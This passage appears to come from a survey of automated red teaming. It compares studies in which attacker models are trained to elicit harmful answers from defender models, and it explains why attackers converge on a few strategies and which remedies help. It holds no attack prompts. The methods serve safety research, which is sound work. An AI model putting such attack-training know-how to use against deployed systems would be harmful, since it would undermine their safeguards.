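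### Safety testing as a game

Red teaming is the practice of looking for weaknesses in a model by trying to make it break its rules. Developers can automate it by training an attacker model to write prompts that make a defender model misbehave, while a third model judges whether each attempt succeeded. Varied attacks matter because a defender trained on one kind of attack may learn to resist only that kind.

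In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026, first posted in 2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, using a method called Self-RedTeam. They motivate it with a theorem about the equilibrium of a simplified game in which refusing to answer always scores 0. The defender could refuse everything, so it must score at least 0 at equilibrium. If any prompt brought its score below 0, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so at equilibrium every answer is safe by the judge's standard. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium, or that the attacker stays varied on the way.

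The researchers measured variety directly, comparing Self-RedTeam with an attacker that trained alone against a fixed defender.

| Measure | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that use the commonest tactic | 86.3% | Under 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| How surprising the attacks are to the original model (perplexity) | 8.62 | 24.74 |

The effective number of tactics gives little weight to rarely used tactics. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied than the lone attacker's by a separate measure based on meaning. The lone attacker's variety fell steadily during training, even though it started from a different request each time.

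Self-play also produced better defenders. On a hard set of harmful prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks, and 37% after self-play.

A changing opponent wasn't enough by itself to keep the attacker varied. In Self-RedTeam, each role reasons in private before it writes. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the self-play attacker became the least varied of all, less varied than even the one that faced a fixed defender.

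In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender as two separate models that took turns, ten steps at a time. The attacker settled on a few approaches even though the defender kept changing. The researchers think this may be why the defender remained weak against attacks unlike those it had trained against.

### Freezing the defender

Tava (2026) reproduced this narrowing with publicly available models in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 test requests, and another model converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Dividing the average distance between these lists by the untrained attacker's average gives the share of the original variety that remains.

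Each round had two attacker updates followed by one defender update. After 12 rounds, or 24 attacker updates, three separate runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their starting variety. In two of the runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times the starting level, then fell.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training. Both models trained in the first version, the defender stayed frozen in the second, and both trained in the third but with the attacker's learning rate halved. Each version ran once, from the same starting models and random seed. The attacker's only reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure.

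| | Both train | Frozen defender | Both train, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety after 12 attacker updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Variety after 24 attacker updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with variety below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The success rates are for attacks on the original, untrained defender. Against a changing defender, the attacker's range of attacks still narrowed, but about six updates later than against a frozen one. By the end, the two full-speed versions had lost nearly the same amount of variety, and the difference of 0.033 was too small to distinguish from chance.

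The gap after 12 updates probably overstates the delay. The first two versions were identical until the first defender update, but their variety already differed by 0.16 by then. Including the three earlier runs, four runs with a changing defender had kept an average of 0.76 after 12 updates, still well above the frozen run's 0.496. Tava planned the analysis of the first 12 updates in advance and decided to continue to 24 after seeing the results, so the later figures are exploratory.

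Much of the halved learning rate's advantage, the largest in the table, came from slower learning. When between 40% and 50% of attacks succeeded, the attacker with the halved rate had kept an average of 0.75 of its variety, compared with 0.93 for the full-speed attacker with a changing defender and 0.68 for the full-speed attacker with a frozen defender. Each average comes from only a few checkpoints.

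### How a small advantage takes over

The reward compares each attack with the other 15 that the attacker wrote for the same request. If 8 of the 16 succeed, each success counts +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it counts about +3.9 and the others about −0.26. If all succeed or all fail, each counts 0. The update makes successful attacks more likely, and the reward has no term favouring attacks that differ from the rest.

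Tava found that successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates in the earlier runs, including the first. In all three versions of the new runs, an attack that resembled a previous success was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a previous failure.

A modest advantage was enough for one opening to account for most attacks. Late in the run where both models trained at full speed, attacks that began with the most common four words succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Over the last four updates, 83% to 88% of all attacks used that opening, which is the kind of concentration the averaging argument predicts.

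The training also penalised departures from the original model, but the penalty's weight was only 0.005. By the earlier formula for a regularised learner, if one text succeeds ten percentage points more often than another, that weight multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{0.1/0.005}=e^{20}$, or about 500 million. The penalty could slow the attacker's training, but it couldn't keep the attacker's texts varied in the long run.

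Updating the defender did little to remove the advantage of attacks that resembled earlier successes. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who learns scissors makes paper a losing move. Here, the advantage was 14.1 points just after a defender update and 12.7 points otherwise, a difference well within chance. Each update lasted only about 12 optimisation steps. The defender learned its training examples almost perfectly, yet in the last four updates between 57% and 65% of new attacks still succeeded against it. More training for the defender might have kept the attacks more varied.

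Some of the measured loss may come from attacks growing longer during training rather than from a loss of strategies. Comparing only attacks of similar length raises the final figures to 0.68 with both models training, 0.57 with a frozen defender and 0.84 at half speed. Tava used one judge and one model of meaning. The experiments never changed the reward, so the evidence that the reward causes the narrowing is indirect.

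### Training against several defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger version of this game at OpenAI. The attacker and a collection of defenders train at the same time, and the attacker can test its ideas on the defender before it submits a final attack.

Over a controlled run, later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker wasn't forgetting old skills or cycling through the same strategies. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good mainly against the defender it had trained with, did worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few approaches. They also say that in preliminary runs of self-play with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of strategies. They give no figures for the attacker-only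 comparison or the preliminary runs.

The researchers report that using many defenders helped, especially defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack. In their demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. A chart shows that many of these attacks didn't work on the other defenders, so the attacker had learned different approaches for different defenders. There is no matching chart for an attacker trained against one defender.

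All nine defenders in the demonstration were frozen, so its results don't depend on a changing opponent. Together they are still a fixed opponent, but the attacker could probe each defender first and then adjust, like the learner in the two-round match of rock-paper-scissors. The demonstration therefore shows that the attacker varied its approach from one defender to another, but not whether it varied its approach against any one of them.

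### Two causes and their remedies

Narrowing in these experiments has two causes that are easy to confuse. A reward that favours whatever succeeds most pushes probability towards the leading approach, even when others work almost as well. A fixed target also lets the leading approach keep its lead. The fixed target can't be the only cause, because attackers still narrowed in the experiments by Tava and by Bullwinkel and colleagues when the defender changed. The reward doesn't explain all of the narrowing either, since Self-RedTeam's attacker narrowed less than the one that faced a fixed defender.

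The remedy for a static target is an opponent that adapts quickly enough to make the current approach fail, or several opponents that require different approaches. The reward needs a term that favors variety, as in the population methods of the previous section. Such a term sets the proportions of the approaches arbitrarily, but this matters less for an attacker used for testing, which doesn't need the exact proportions of an equilibrium.

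| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Tried by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the defender too | Static target | Liu and colleagues, in Self-RedTeam | Much more variety, but only with private reasoning |
| Train the defender too | Static target | Tava | Later narrowing, similar end point |
| Train against several defenders | Static target | Wallace and colleagues | Different attacks for different defenders |
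| Reward randomness in the choice of words | Reward | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Slightly more variety, hard to tune |
| Stabilise randomness in the choice of words | Reward | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Same dominant strategy |

Remedies that act on individual words seem not to address the problem, because an attacker can phrase one strategy in many ways. Tava's data are consistent with this. A measure of how much the attacks' wording overlapped hardly changed during training, while the spread of their meanings fell by about half in the two full-speed runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, varying the attacker's instructions, and training against a pool of defenders, but they tried none of these. They cite Beutel and colleagues (2024), who added a reward for difference in meaning and obtained attacks that were both effective and varied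 against a fixed defender, so changing the reward can help even when the opponent stays the same.

A reward for novelty also needs to compare each output with those from earlier iterations. *R-Diverse* (2026) studied self-play in which one model sets questions for another to solve. When the reward compared each question only with others in the same batch, the question-setter cycled through the same types of question across iterations. Comparing questions by their wording also missed those that were worded differently but called for the same reasoning.

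A direct test would train attackers with and without a reward for varied strategies, against both frozen and changing defenders, with several runs of each combination. None of these studies ran such a test. Tava changed the defender but kept the reward the same, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tried their two remedies for lost randomness only against a defender that was also learning.
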